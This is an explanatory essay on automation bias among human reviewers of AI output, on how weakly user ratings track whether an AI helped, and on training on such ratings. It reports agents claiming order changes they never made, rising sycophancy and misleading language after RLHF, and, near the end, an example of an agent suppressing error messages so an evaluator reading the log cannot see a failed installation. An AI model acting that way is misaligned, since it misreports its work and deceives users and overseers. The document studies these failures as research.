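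The students made these errors even though they underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. Students who thought wrong instructions were more frequent followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka's text describes this relationship the other way round, but the correlations are clear.) Commission errors correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with feeling that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

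### Expertise, training and accountability

Institutions often respond to such errors by adding a second reviewer or telling people to check. Skitka tested both with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. The second person also had to solve multiplication problems, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties, so two people with nothing else to do might have done better. An on-screen reminder to verify each instruction did not help either.

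The researchers also varied the training. Students who were told only that they *could* check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those told that they *must* check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Only students who were taught about automation bias, including how both kinds of error arise, followed significantly fewer, with an average of 2.59. That was still more than two in five of the wrong instructions, and these students missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. The EU's AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias, but in this study awareness reduced only commission errors, not omission errors.

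The difference makes sense because people can check an instruction, and training can remind them to do so. To catch an omission, they have to keep watching everything without any prompt from the system, which takes continual effort.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. Automation bias affects both experts and novices, whether they work in teams or alone, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Practice alone does not overcome complacency. This fits Skitka's result, in which the most effective training reduced commission errors but did not come close to eliminating them.

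In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people check more, or conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more. An organisation can make a reviewer responsible by having them sign a form, but this experiment gives no reason to think that signing will make them more careful.

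When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they also tended to "remember" seeing cues they expected but that had not been there. A reviewer could therefore say sincerely that she had checked an output when she hadn't, so her word is weak evidence that she checked it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a BI-RADS category, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, they saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right on the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

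| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better than less experienced ones, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the images. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups did about equally well, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would not learn which of them could catch the system's mistakes.

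These percentages do not carry over to ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to what they think is an AI. A 30% error rate is also far higher than a hospital should accept. And the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading. If the inexperienced readers would have got 65% of these images right unaided, for example, a wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy by about 45 percentage points and a right one raised it by 15.

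Omission errors also occur in mammography. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that many of them hardly looked at the evidence, rather than weighing it and siding with the AI.

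Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations.

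Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. That difference is an average across all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it was about 28 points per flawed case. The training may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

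A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides a way to measure how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but a random draw decided whether the doctor could see them.

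When the assistant was wrong and the doctor could see its suggestion, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, the two matched in 19 of 47 (40%). The adjusted difference was 17 points, with an interval from −3 to 37. That range includes both a serious bias and no bias, so the trial is weak evidence of automation bias. It is much stronger evidence that counting how often people agree with wrong advice overstates the bias, because doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion.

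The assistant also helped doctors include the right diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 74.6% of consultations when they could see it and 62.3% when they could not. Doctors who could see it rated their satisfaction at 4.46 out of 5. One author works for the company that makes the assistant, but the adjudicators did not know which diagnoses came from assisted consultations.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each, either alone or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. This is the largest experiment with language models by number of doctors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases. The rate was 30% for those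 who saw step-by-step reasoning and between 63% and 80% for those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses.

This is surprising, because doctors routinely use such lists to keep an open mind. A list may make its first entry look as if someone has already considered the alternatives. But the model also made different mistakes in different formats, and the wrong answers at the top of its lists may have been ones radiologists found tempting anyway.

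Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 points ahead of those who worked alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find the model's errors. The data don't clearly support this, since radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with the model's errors about as often as those who saw only its diagnosis. They may have gained more by accepting correct advice than by rejecting wrong advice.

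The doctors who gain most from AI may also be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital would naturally give such a tool to its junior doctors first, but when the AI was wrong in Dratsch's experiment, the inexperienced readers did worst.

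There is less evidence from real clinics, but it is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient and others did not. Neither a classifier nor a comparison of five aspects of care, including diagnosis and treatment, could tell the two groups' notes apart. The doctors who received the assessment evidently did not copy it wholesale. This similarity does not show whether they caught the chatbot's errors, because a doctor who wrongly accepted one assessment in fifty would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

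### How missed errors distort the reviewer's estimate

Missed errors also affect what a reviewer believes about the system. If the system makes errors at rate e and she catches a fraction c of them, she sees an error rate of only e × c. The rest, e × (1 − c), get through without her knowing.

Suppose a system gets 4% of its outputs wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Then, because she trusts the system more, she becomes less careful and catches only a quarter. The last row of the table shows a different case, in which she stays careful and the system improves.

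| Per 1,000 outputs | Errors made | Errors she sees | Errors she misses | Error rate she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 4%, c = 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| e = 4%, c = 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 | 1% |
| e = 2%, c = 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1% |

As the reviewer becomes less careful, the system appears to her to improve from 98% to 99% accurate, while the number of errors that get through rises from 20 to 30. She would see the same improvement if she had stayed as careful and the system had made half as many errors, but then only ten would get through. She therefore cannot tell from her own experience whether to relax or worry.

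If the apparent improvement makes her relax further, she will catch even fewer errors. If her catch rate halves again, to 12.5%, she will see five errors and miss 35. She could correct for the misses by dividing the error rate she sees by her catch rate, c, but only if she knew c. If she sees an error rate of 1% and assumes that she still catches half the errors, she will estimate that the system is wrong 2% of the time, when the true figure is 4%.

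This assumes that she never flags a correct output as wrong and never learns later of errors she missed. In practice, some missed errors come to light, as when a customer complains or a patient returns. If a fraction f of them do, she eventually sees an error rate of e × [c + f × (1 − c)]. With f at 20%, she would learn of 24 errors per 1,000 when she is careful and 16 when she is not. The system would still seem to have improved, though by less than if she got no later feedback. She would see the true 40 in both cases only if every missed error came to light.

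Feedback does not always correct a false belief. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI labelled fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment, though all were equally sensitive. Doctors treated a series of these patients and saw results that contradicted the labels, yet struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

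Reviewers who miss a system's errors do not always overrate it. Skitka's students noticed only three or four of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Based on those failures alone, they should have estimated that it announced about 96% of events. They estimated 81%, perhaps because the researchers had warned them about the aid or because the failures they noticed were memorable.

### Rejecting good advice

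People can also trust a system too little. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the alternative. In their review of earlier research, He and colleagues report that people lose confidence in an AI faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistakes. Other experiments have found the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, where people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. Experts may discount such advice more than laypeople do.

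A reviewer could show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, because she loses trust only over the errors she notices. One absurd mistake might put her off a system that is usually right, while she misses dozens of plausible ones, which don't affect her opinion.

Aversion to AI can cause more errors than automation bias. Suppose a person working alone gets 20% of cases wrong and an AI gets 4% wrong. Over 1,000 cases, she would let 40 errors through if she accepted everything the AI produced, but would make 200 if she ignored it and did the work herself.

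Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American doctors on up to six written cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, as summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have gained so little because they rejected the model's correct answers, or they may not have known how to ask it for a full diagnosis, in which case aversion had little to do with the result.

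### When the system outperforms its reviewer

According to Medical Economics, a recent essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argues that where AI is consistently better than people, it also does better without a person involved. He et al. similarly note that in most studies of human–AI decisions, AI alone does better than people and AI together. If so, a reviewer who approves everything might get better results than one who tries to improve on the AI.

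Suppose again that a system gets 40 of 1,000 outputs wrong. A reviewer catches 20 of the errors and corrects 16 of them. If she also overrules 1% of the 960 correct outputs, she introduces about ten errors, and the total falls from 40 to 34. If she overrules 2% of them, she introduces about 19, and the total rises to 43. Because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones, mistakenly overruling even a small share of them can introduce more errors than she fixes.

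Even when people do better with an aid than without it, automation bias keeps them less accurate than they would be with good checking. Skitka's students scored higher with the aid than without it, but still fell about six events short of the score they could have reached. A comparison with unaided work alone would not show this shortfall. A real reviewer's chance of making up such a shortfall depends on having information that the system lacks. The students had gauges that were always right. A radiologist may have examined the patient, or may know that the scanner was faulty that morning. A reviewer who is less skilled than the AI and has only its output to go on has little chance of improving it.

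The harm that errors cause matters as well as their number. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the assistant helped most with the hardest cases, but doctors did about 8 points worse with it on the easiest quarter. The AI could be leading doctors to abandon diagnoses they would have got right. The drop could also be regression to the mean, because the researchers classed a case as easy when unaided doctors had done well on it, and some of that was luck. If the effect is real, a hospital could gain several difficult diagnoses and lose a few obvious ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on which patients the mistakes would harm.

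Checking can also reveal that a system has changed, even if the reviewer misses most errors. Suppose an update makes an AI misread every scan from one type of machine. A reviewer who catches only a quarter of errors has a 94% chance of catching at least one of the first ten misreadings (1 − 0.75¹⁰), and one may be enough to make someone investigate. But that figure holds only if she is equally likely to catch each error, whether or not she missed the last one. If she no longer looks closely at scans the AI marks as clear, and the updated AI marks all ten misread scans as clear, she could miss every one.

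## Whether user ratings show that an AI helped

Reviewers whose job is to catch an AI's errors miss many of them, and ordinary users aren't even asked to check an answer before they give it a thumbs-up. The only way to find out how well a rating shows that the AI helped is to compare it with an outcome that someone has checked.

The timing of a rating affects what it can show. People who compare two answers usually choose before using either, so they are predicting which will help more. Users give a satisfaction score at the end of a conversation, which may be too early to know whether the AI helped. For example, an airline customer may rate an AI that says it changed their booking before they get to the airport and find out whether it did. Users can give a thumbs-up at any point, and many never do.

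### Preferences as forecasts of help

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested how accurate these forecasts are. They had 126 people answer 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions in Planorama, an online tool they built. For each question, language models had written two plans that split it into steps without giving the answer. Users saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately, or called it a tie. They then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to follow it, using a calculator or a web search. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

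The researchers counted a plan as helpful if people using it answered correctly on their first try and quickly. Since nobody could usefully answer the same question twice, each plan had different users, and one might happen to go to better solvers. To allow for this, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. Here an item is a question combined with one of its plans. In simplified form, a user with skill θ answers an item of difficulty β correctly with probability

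P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where γ measures how sharply success depends on skill. A similar equation covers the time taken for correct answers. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower β is the more helpful.

Suppose γ is 1. Plan A has a difficulty of 0.5 and goes to users with a skill of 1.5, while plan B has a difficulty of 0 and goes to users with a skill of 0. Plan A's users get 73% right and plan B's get 50%, but plan B is better because plan A's users would have got 82% right with it.

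The table shows how often different predictors picked the plan that helped users more, with ties counted as half. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Predictor | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's opinion of which plan would help users | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's own success when following the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |

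With about 150 questions of each kind, chance alone could easily produce either of the users' figures.

Part of the shortfall may come from how helpfulness was measured. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers could not always be sure which of two plans was better, and even a perfect judge would have scored below 100%. But the better plan was partly predictable. GPT-4o's own success predicted the better trivia plan 62.7% of the time, which is unlikely to be luck, whereas users' preferences hardly predicted which plan was better.

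Individual taste does not explain the gap. A majority might prefer a plan that helps few people even if each user knows what suits them, but then users should have done better when they happened to receive the plan they had chosen. Balepur and colleagues found that users' accuracy and speed were mostly about the same with the plan they had preferred as with the one they had rejected. The test could have missed a small advantage, but tailoring plans to each user's stated preferences would evidently not have made the plans much more helpful.

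Users judged plans partly by features they could see at a glance. They preferred shorter plans and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Five such features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences, but at most 5% of the variation in how helpful the plans were.

Some flaws also appear only when someone tries the plan. For a trivia question about the notable works of the film-maker Andrew Stanton, one plan told users to look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but five typed that phrase into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page. Everyone with the first plan answered correctly, compared with 67% of those with the second. Neither plan contained a false statement. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans and found that most came from carrying out a valid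 step badly, so checking the plans for errors would not have found the problem either.

### Satisfaction when the task has failed

Someone who rates a conversation afterwards has more information than someone choosing between two plans, but may still not see whether the task succeeded. Companies that compare versions of a customer-service AI often have another AI play the customer and then score the conversations for quality. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared such scores with a largely automatic check of the result, such as whether the shop's database contained the changes the customer had asked for.

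Three people read the same 150 conversations and rated each from 1 to 7. A conversation counted as satisfactory if its average rating was 5 or more. The task had failed in 57.5% of the satisfactory conversations, a share called the *satisfaction–success gap*.

| | Task failed | Task succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated satisfactory | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Rated lower | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
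| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Of the conversations the panel rated satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, almost the same as the 57.3% of all conversations in the last row. A good rating therefore did not help a developer tell whether the customer got what they asked for. The overall rate is needed to interpret the 57.5%. If 90% of all conversations had failed, the ratings would have been quite useful, because choosing the satisfactory ones would have cut the failure rate by more than a third. If only 20% had failed, a good rating would have been a warning sign.

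A likelihood ratio like the one for smooth writing expresses the same result without the base rate:

L = P(satisfied | success) / P(satisfied | failure).

The panel was satisfied with 17 of the 64 successes (26.6%) and 23 of the 86 failures (26.7%). The ratio of these two rates, L, is 0.99, which is so close to 1 that the ratings gave almost no information about whether the AI had succeeded. Ratings are informative about success when L is well above 1 and misleading when it is well below 1.

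The sample of 40 satisfactory conversations is small, so their true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. But across all 150 conversations, satisfaction and success had a correlation of −0.15, which makes a strong positive link very unlikely. The panel's ratings of how helpful the agent seemed were no better at indicating success, since 63.3% of the conversations rated highly for helpfulness had failed.

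In one conversation, a customer asked to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-necked polyester shirt. The agent said it had made both changes, and the panel rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but the agent had left one pending order unchanged. Twelve of its 13 database commands were correct, so a "failed" task can be nearly complete, but the customer would still have received a shirt he didn't want.

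A panel rated conversations between AI agents and a simulated customer, after researchers had deliberately impaired some of the agents. One agent had a step limit that cut it off before it could finish. It completed none of its tasks, yet its average rating of 4.6 was higher than that of some working versions. The panel could hardly have noticed the failures, because its members saw only the visible messages and were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". The experiment therefore shows that satisfaction and success can be unrelated, but not that people would be unable to judge success if they were asked to and given the evidence.

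An AI judge with more evidence did better. It read the customer's goal and the agent's commands as well as the messages, and before anything else it scored whether the agent followed company policy and resolved the task. Across about 3,700 conversations with 25 versions of the agent, 40.2% of all tasks failed, compared with 20.0% of the tasks the judge accepted. Another AI judge, which played an ordinary shopper and saw only the messages, did no better than chance at telling successes from failures, with an AUC of 0.49 (chance is 0.5). The better-informed judge had an AUC of 0.73.

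Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to what each judge could see. That is plausible, because an agent's message that it changed an order looks the same whether or not it did, while the list of commands shows what the agent did. But one judge was also told to assess whether the task was resolved, and the other how the conversation felt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the instructions.

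The gap between 20.0% and 57.5% also overstates the informed judge's advantage over the human panel, because the two figures come from different samples. On the panel's own 150 conversations, 30 of the 63 that the judge accepted had failed (47.6%), only about ten points below the base rate. The judge also gave full marks to the T-shirt conversation.

The rates also differed by task. Among the conversations that the AI shopper found satisfactory, 24.1% of those in the shop and 62.1% of those at the airline had failed. In a separate set of mathematics tutoring sessions, people rated 31 at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of these (38.7%) had ended with a wrong answer. One tutor worked out that each of 11 players makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and received 10 out of 10. A high rating therefore does not guarantee a correct answer. But these three percentages do not show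 where ratings are most informative, because the overall failure rates for the three tasks may differ by as much as the percentages do.

Average satisfaction over many conversations can still reveal large differences between agents. Claude Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of its tasks, and the AI shopper rated it almost 6 out of 7 on average. Mistral Small completed about 30% and averaged around 4. The averages were much less reliable in the middle of the range. Versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 both averaged about 5.6, although one completed 37% of its tasks and the other 74%.

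### Ratings from real users

People who read someone else's conversation with an AI may be poor judges of how satisfied that user was. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied a cooking and home-repair assistant that was open to all American users of Amazon's Alexa. They had three people read 100 of the conversations and guess how satisfied the user had been. The readers' ratings correlated well with one another (0.70) but poorly with the users' own (0.24), and were lower on average than the users'. Agreement among readers is therefore weak evidence that users would agree with them.

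Users' own ratings were higher when they got further in a task. Across more than 5,000 rated conversations, users who never started a task gave an average of 3.05 out of 5, and those who completed one gave 4.17. Someone who has reached the last step of a recipe can judge the food, which a reader of the conversation can't do. Some of the difference may arise because people who like an assistant are more likely to keep going. No one checked how the food turned out.

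*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports an even closer link for voice assistants. On tasks in which the assistant had to call on other software, the share of steps it completed correlated at 0.87 with users' satisfaction. A correlation that high was probably calculated from averages for whole models rather than from single conversations. Even so, the model that completed more steps did not always get the higher satisfaction score. GPT-4o mini completed 64.1% of the steps and scored 4.27 out of 6, while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.2% and scored 4.43.

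The link between user ratings and whether the AI helped is much weaker in programming. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected star ratings from users of OpenHands, an AI agent that writes and edits code. When users gave higher ratings, they were slightly more likely to save the agent's changes (a correlation of 0.10) and to send them to a shared copy of the project (0.12). The larger correlation accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in ratings. Saving code is a rough measure of success, since people also save code that later breaks and abandon good code they no longer need. But if ratings mostly reflected whether the work was usable, the correlations should have been stronger.

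Users also preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 overall, although GPT-5 did better on six of seven standard tests. The users could still be right, because the tests mostly measure how well an agent solves a well-specified problem alone, and these users were working with the agent, typically over several messages. A model that solves more problems unaided may be worse at understanding a vague request.

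Few people leave ratings, which can distort the average. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 sessions go badly, and that 6% of satisfied users leave a rating but only 1% of dissatisfied ones do. The developer then sees 48 good ratings and two bad ones, so 96% of the ratings are good though only 80% of the sessions went well. The distortion was probably modest in the OpenHands data, where about 5% of interactions received a rating. Chen and colleagues found that people who left ratings had sent more messages than those who didn't, but that the two groups' sessions were otherwise similar, including in how the agent failed.

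Agents are harder for users to judge because users often learn the outcome from the agent itself. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users with different personalities. Among the cases where performance dropped, the agent's final reply was inconsistent with what had happened in 45% of those where information was lost and 26% of those where an action was lost. Users who believe such a reply would have good reason to be satisfied with the agent's work.

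### When ratings point the wrong way

The quality that earns a response a good rating may sometimes also harm the user. In January 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of conversations in which its model Claude could have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, someone might ask whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user may form a false belief. If it then drafts a confrontational message, the user may send something they would never have written themselves. An automated classifier graded each conversation's potential for such harm from none to severe. Severe potential was rare, ranging from about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs to one in 6,000 for actions.

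Anthropic ran the same analysis on conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the baseline, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. The share fell below the baseline when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not theirs. Some of these users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. But the ratings stayed high when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

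What the users knew can explain this difference. Someone whose message has started a family quarrel has seen the result of the advice, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy has not discovered that the belief is false, so they think Claude has helped them understand what is going on.

The low ratings among users who showed regret are less surprising than they look, because the analysis often relied on regret to identify conversations where harm had occurred. Regret that came a week later would not appear in the conversation, and the original thumbs-up would stand. The analysis also did not test how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply, so it cannot show that they preferred the distorting one. People tend to rate conversations they find very good or very bad, so the results may not hold for ordinary ones. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to treat a thumbs-up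 as evidence that advice was sound.

Ratings may also mislead about learning. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people worked with an AI assistant and later without it. Those who later did better alone had found the assistant less easy to use (4.03 compared with 4.39), put in more effort, and rated their own performance with the assistant lower (2.72 compared with 3.66). More thoughtful people might notice more difficulties and learn more, so the study does not show that a less convenient assistant teaches better.

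### What only the user can report

User feedback is still useful, especially when users write what is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two language models revise answers that users had objected to or corrected in real conversations. Each model revised each answer twice, once with the user's comment and once without it. The larger model resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

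Some of that gain was almost guaranteed, because the test was whether the revision dealt with the comment. The grader was also an AI, and on real conversations its grades agreed only loosely with a person's. The researchers therefore ran a cleaner test on 2,000 answers in which an AI had planted a known error, such as a reversed condition in a program. The smaller model fixed 77.9% of these errors with a simulated user's comment and 42.7% without one. The larger model improved less, from 86.3% to 95.6%, since it could find most of the errors without a comment.

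AI judges often failed to recognise the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real conversations in which only the revision that used the user's comment fixed the issue, then asked an AI judge to choose the better of the two revisions. It chose correctly in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A developer who relied on that judge might conclude that user comments were useless.

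About half of the users' comments (47.9%) would have applied to anyone who asked the same question. The rest were personal. For example, someone asks for a pasta recipe, then adds that it should be vegan. An outside judge could not have found fault with the original recipe, because only the user knew it had to be vegan.

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, which studied a tool that writes research reports tailored to the reader. The tool did well on automated tests with simulated users. The team then interviewed 21 researchers while they used it, and they were satisfied with 73% of its output. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common faults that the automated tests had missed, such as suggestions that were too narrow and claims about a researcher's interests that fitted only some of their papers. Four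 AI judges were no better at predicting what users would like or dislike than always guessing the more common answer. The users were less reliable about how the tool would help them later. Some expected it to save them a great deal of time, which the team notes is hard for anyone to predict.

Checking only whether a task was completed can miss these needs. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) also used simulated users. One personality was a customer who doubted their own memory and wanted the assistant to check a fact against their account. Assistants averaged 78.7 on completing this customer's tasks, the highest for any personality, but 37.1 on meeting the customer's needs, the lowest.

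### Which ratings to rely on

A rating's value as evidence depends mainly on what the user knows when giving it. The last column of the table applies the likelihood ratio L to different kinds of task. Only the entry for bookings and orders is calculated, and the others are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Task or question | What the user knows when rating | Value of the rating |
|---|---|---|
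| Whether the answer suits the user's tastes and needs | The answer and their own wishes | Informative; often the only source |
| Following a recipe or a repair guide | How far they got | Informative (L above 1), though other things affect it |
| Writing code with an agent | Whether the program seems to work | Weakly informative |
| Choosing a plan before trying it | How the plan reads | Nearly empty (L close to 1) |
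| Changing a booking or an order | What the agent reports | Empty (L = 0.99 in the panel's ratings) |
| Practising a skill | How easy the practice felt | Can mislead (L may be below 1) |
| Advice that confirms a false belief | That the AI agreed | Misleading |

The rows describe what people know at one moment, which can change. A customer who gives an agent five stars at the end of a chat might give it one star when the wrong shirt arrives. Asking again a week later would make the rating far more informative, but it would add little if the user had a false belief that nothing challenged during that week.

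## What happens when AI is trained on mistaken ratings

If a customer gives an agent a high rating without knowing that it failed to change his order, his mistake affects almost nobody else. Such mistakes matter more when a developer trains a model on many of these ratings, because training makes highly rated replies more common for everyone. Training also favours replies that people overrate, because these can score highly without being good.

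### Choosing the best-rated answer

The simplest way to optimise a model's output for ratings is *best-of-n selection*. The model writes n answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating. RLHF instead adjusts the model so that it tends to write highly rated answers. Both methods favour highly rated answers, but the effect of best-of-n selection is easier to calculate.

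Let R be an answer's rating and B its true benefit, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, an answer rated R has an expected benefit of r · R. Let M(n) be the expected highest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best-rated answer then has an expected benefit of

E[B] = r · M(n).

For 16 answers, M is about 1.77. The chosen answer's rating is therefore 1.77 standard deviations above average whatever r is, but its benefit depends on r:

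| | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in rating | 1.03 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
| Gain in benefit if r = 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Gain in benefit if r = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in benefit if r = −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.26 | −0.49 |

The −0.15 matches the correlation between satisfaction and success in the 150 customer-service conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues had people rate. With so few conversations, the true correlation could be zero.

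A weak signal still improves the answers, but slowly. With r at 0.3, choosing from 16 answers gains slightly less than the 0.56 a perfect judge would gain by choosing from two. Matching the 1.77 a perfect judge gains from 16 would take hundreds of millions of answers. Selection gains nothing when r is zero, and when r is negative, each extra answer makes the expected result worse. A developer who tracked only the ratings would see the same improvement in all three cases.

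The formula assumes that r stays the same however hard the developer optimises, which is probably too optimistic. Training can lead a model to give answers unlike those used to measure r. If a model rarely flatters its users, their ratings may follow quality fairly well, but that link can weaken once flattery becomes the easiest way to raise the score. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it.

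Ratings can also reward usefulness and flattery at once. If ratings correlate at 0.3 with each, picking the highest-rated of 16 answers raises both by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. A model can therefore become more useful and also more prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which such a bias in preference data carries over to the reward and then to the model's behaviour.

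*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language measured in the paper's marketplace test also became much more common. On political questions the increases were smaller, at about 10% for vague "weasel words" and 4% for *paltering* (misleading people with true statements).

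### When evaluators see only part of the work

Evaluators often cannot see everything an AI did. ChatGPT users, for example, don't see all the web pages it read before answering. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows what RLHF rewards in such cases.

For any sequence of events s, they compare its true value, G(s), with the value an evaluator would expect from the visible part, G_obs(s). The evaluator's overestimate and underestimate are

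E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

A *policy* is a model's way of choosing what to do. Let J be a policy's average true value and J_obs its average apparent value. With unlimited data, standard RLHF finds a policy with the highest J_obs, which may not have the highest J. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such a policy can differ from the truly best one:

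- *Deceptive inflation*: evaluators overestimate the policy more on average, and its apparent value is higher.
- *Overjustification*: evaluators underestimate the policy less on average, but its true value is lower.

They prove that if RLHF picks a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same state of the world always looks the same to the evaluator. Since G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, a policy's J_obs − J equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy that RLHF picks has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger, which means its average overestimate is larger, its average underestimate is smaller, or both.

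In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install some software, and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or it can suppress error messages. If it suppresses them, a failed installation leaves nothing in the log, just as if the agent had never tried.

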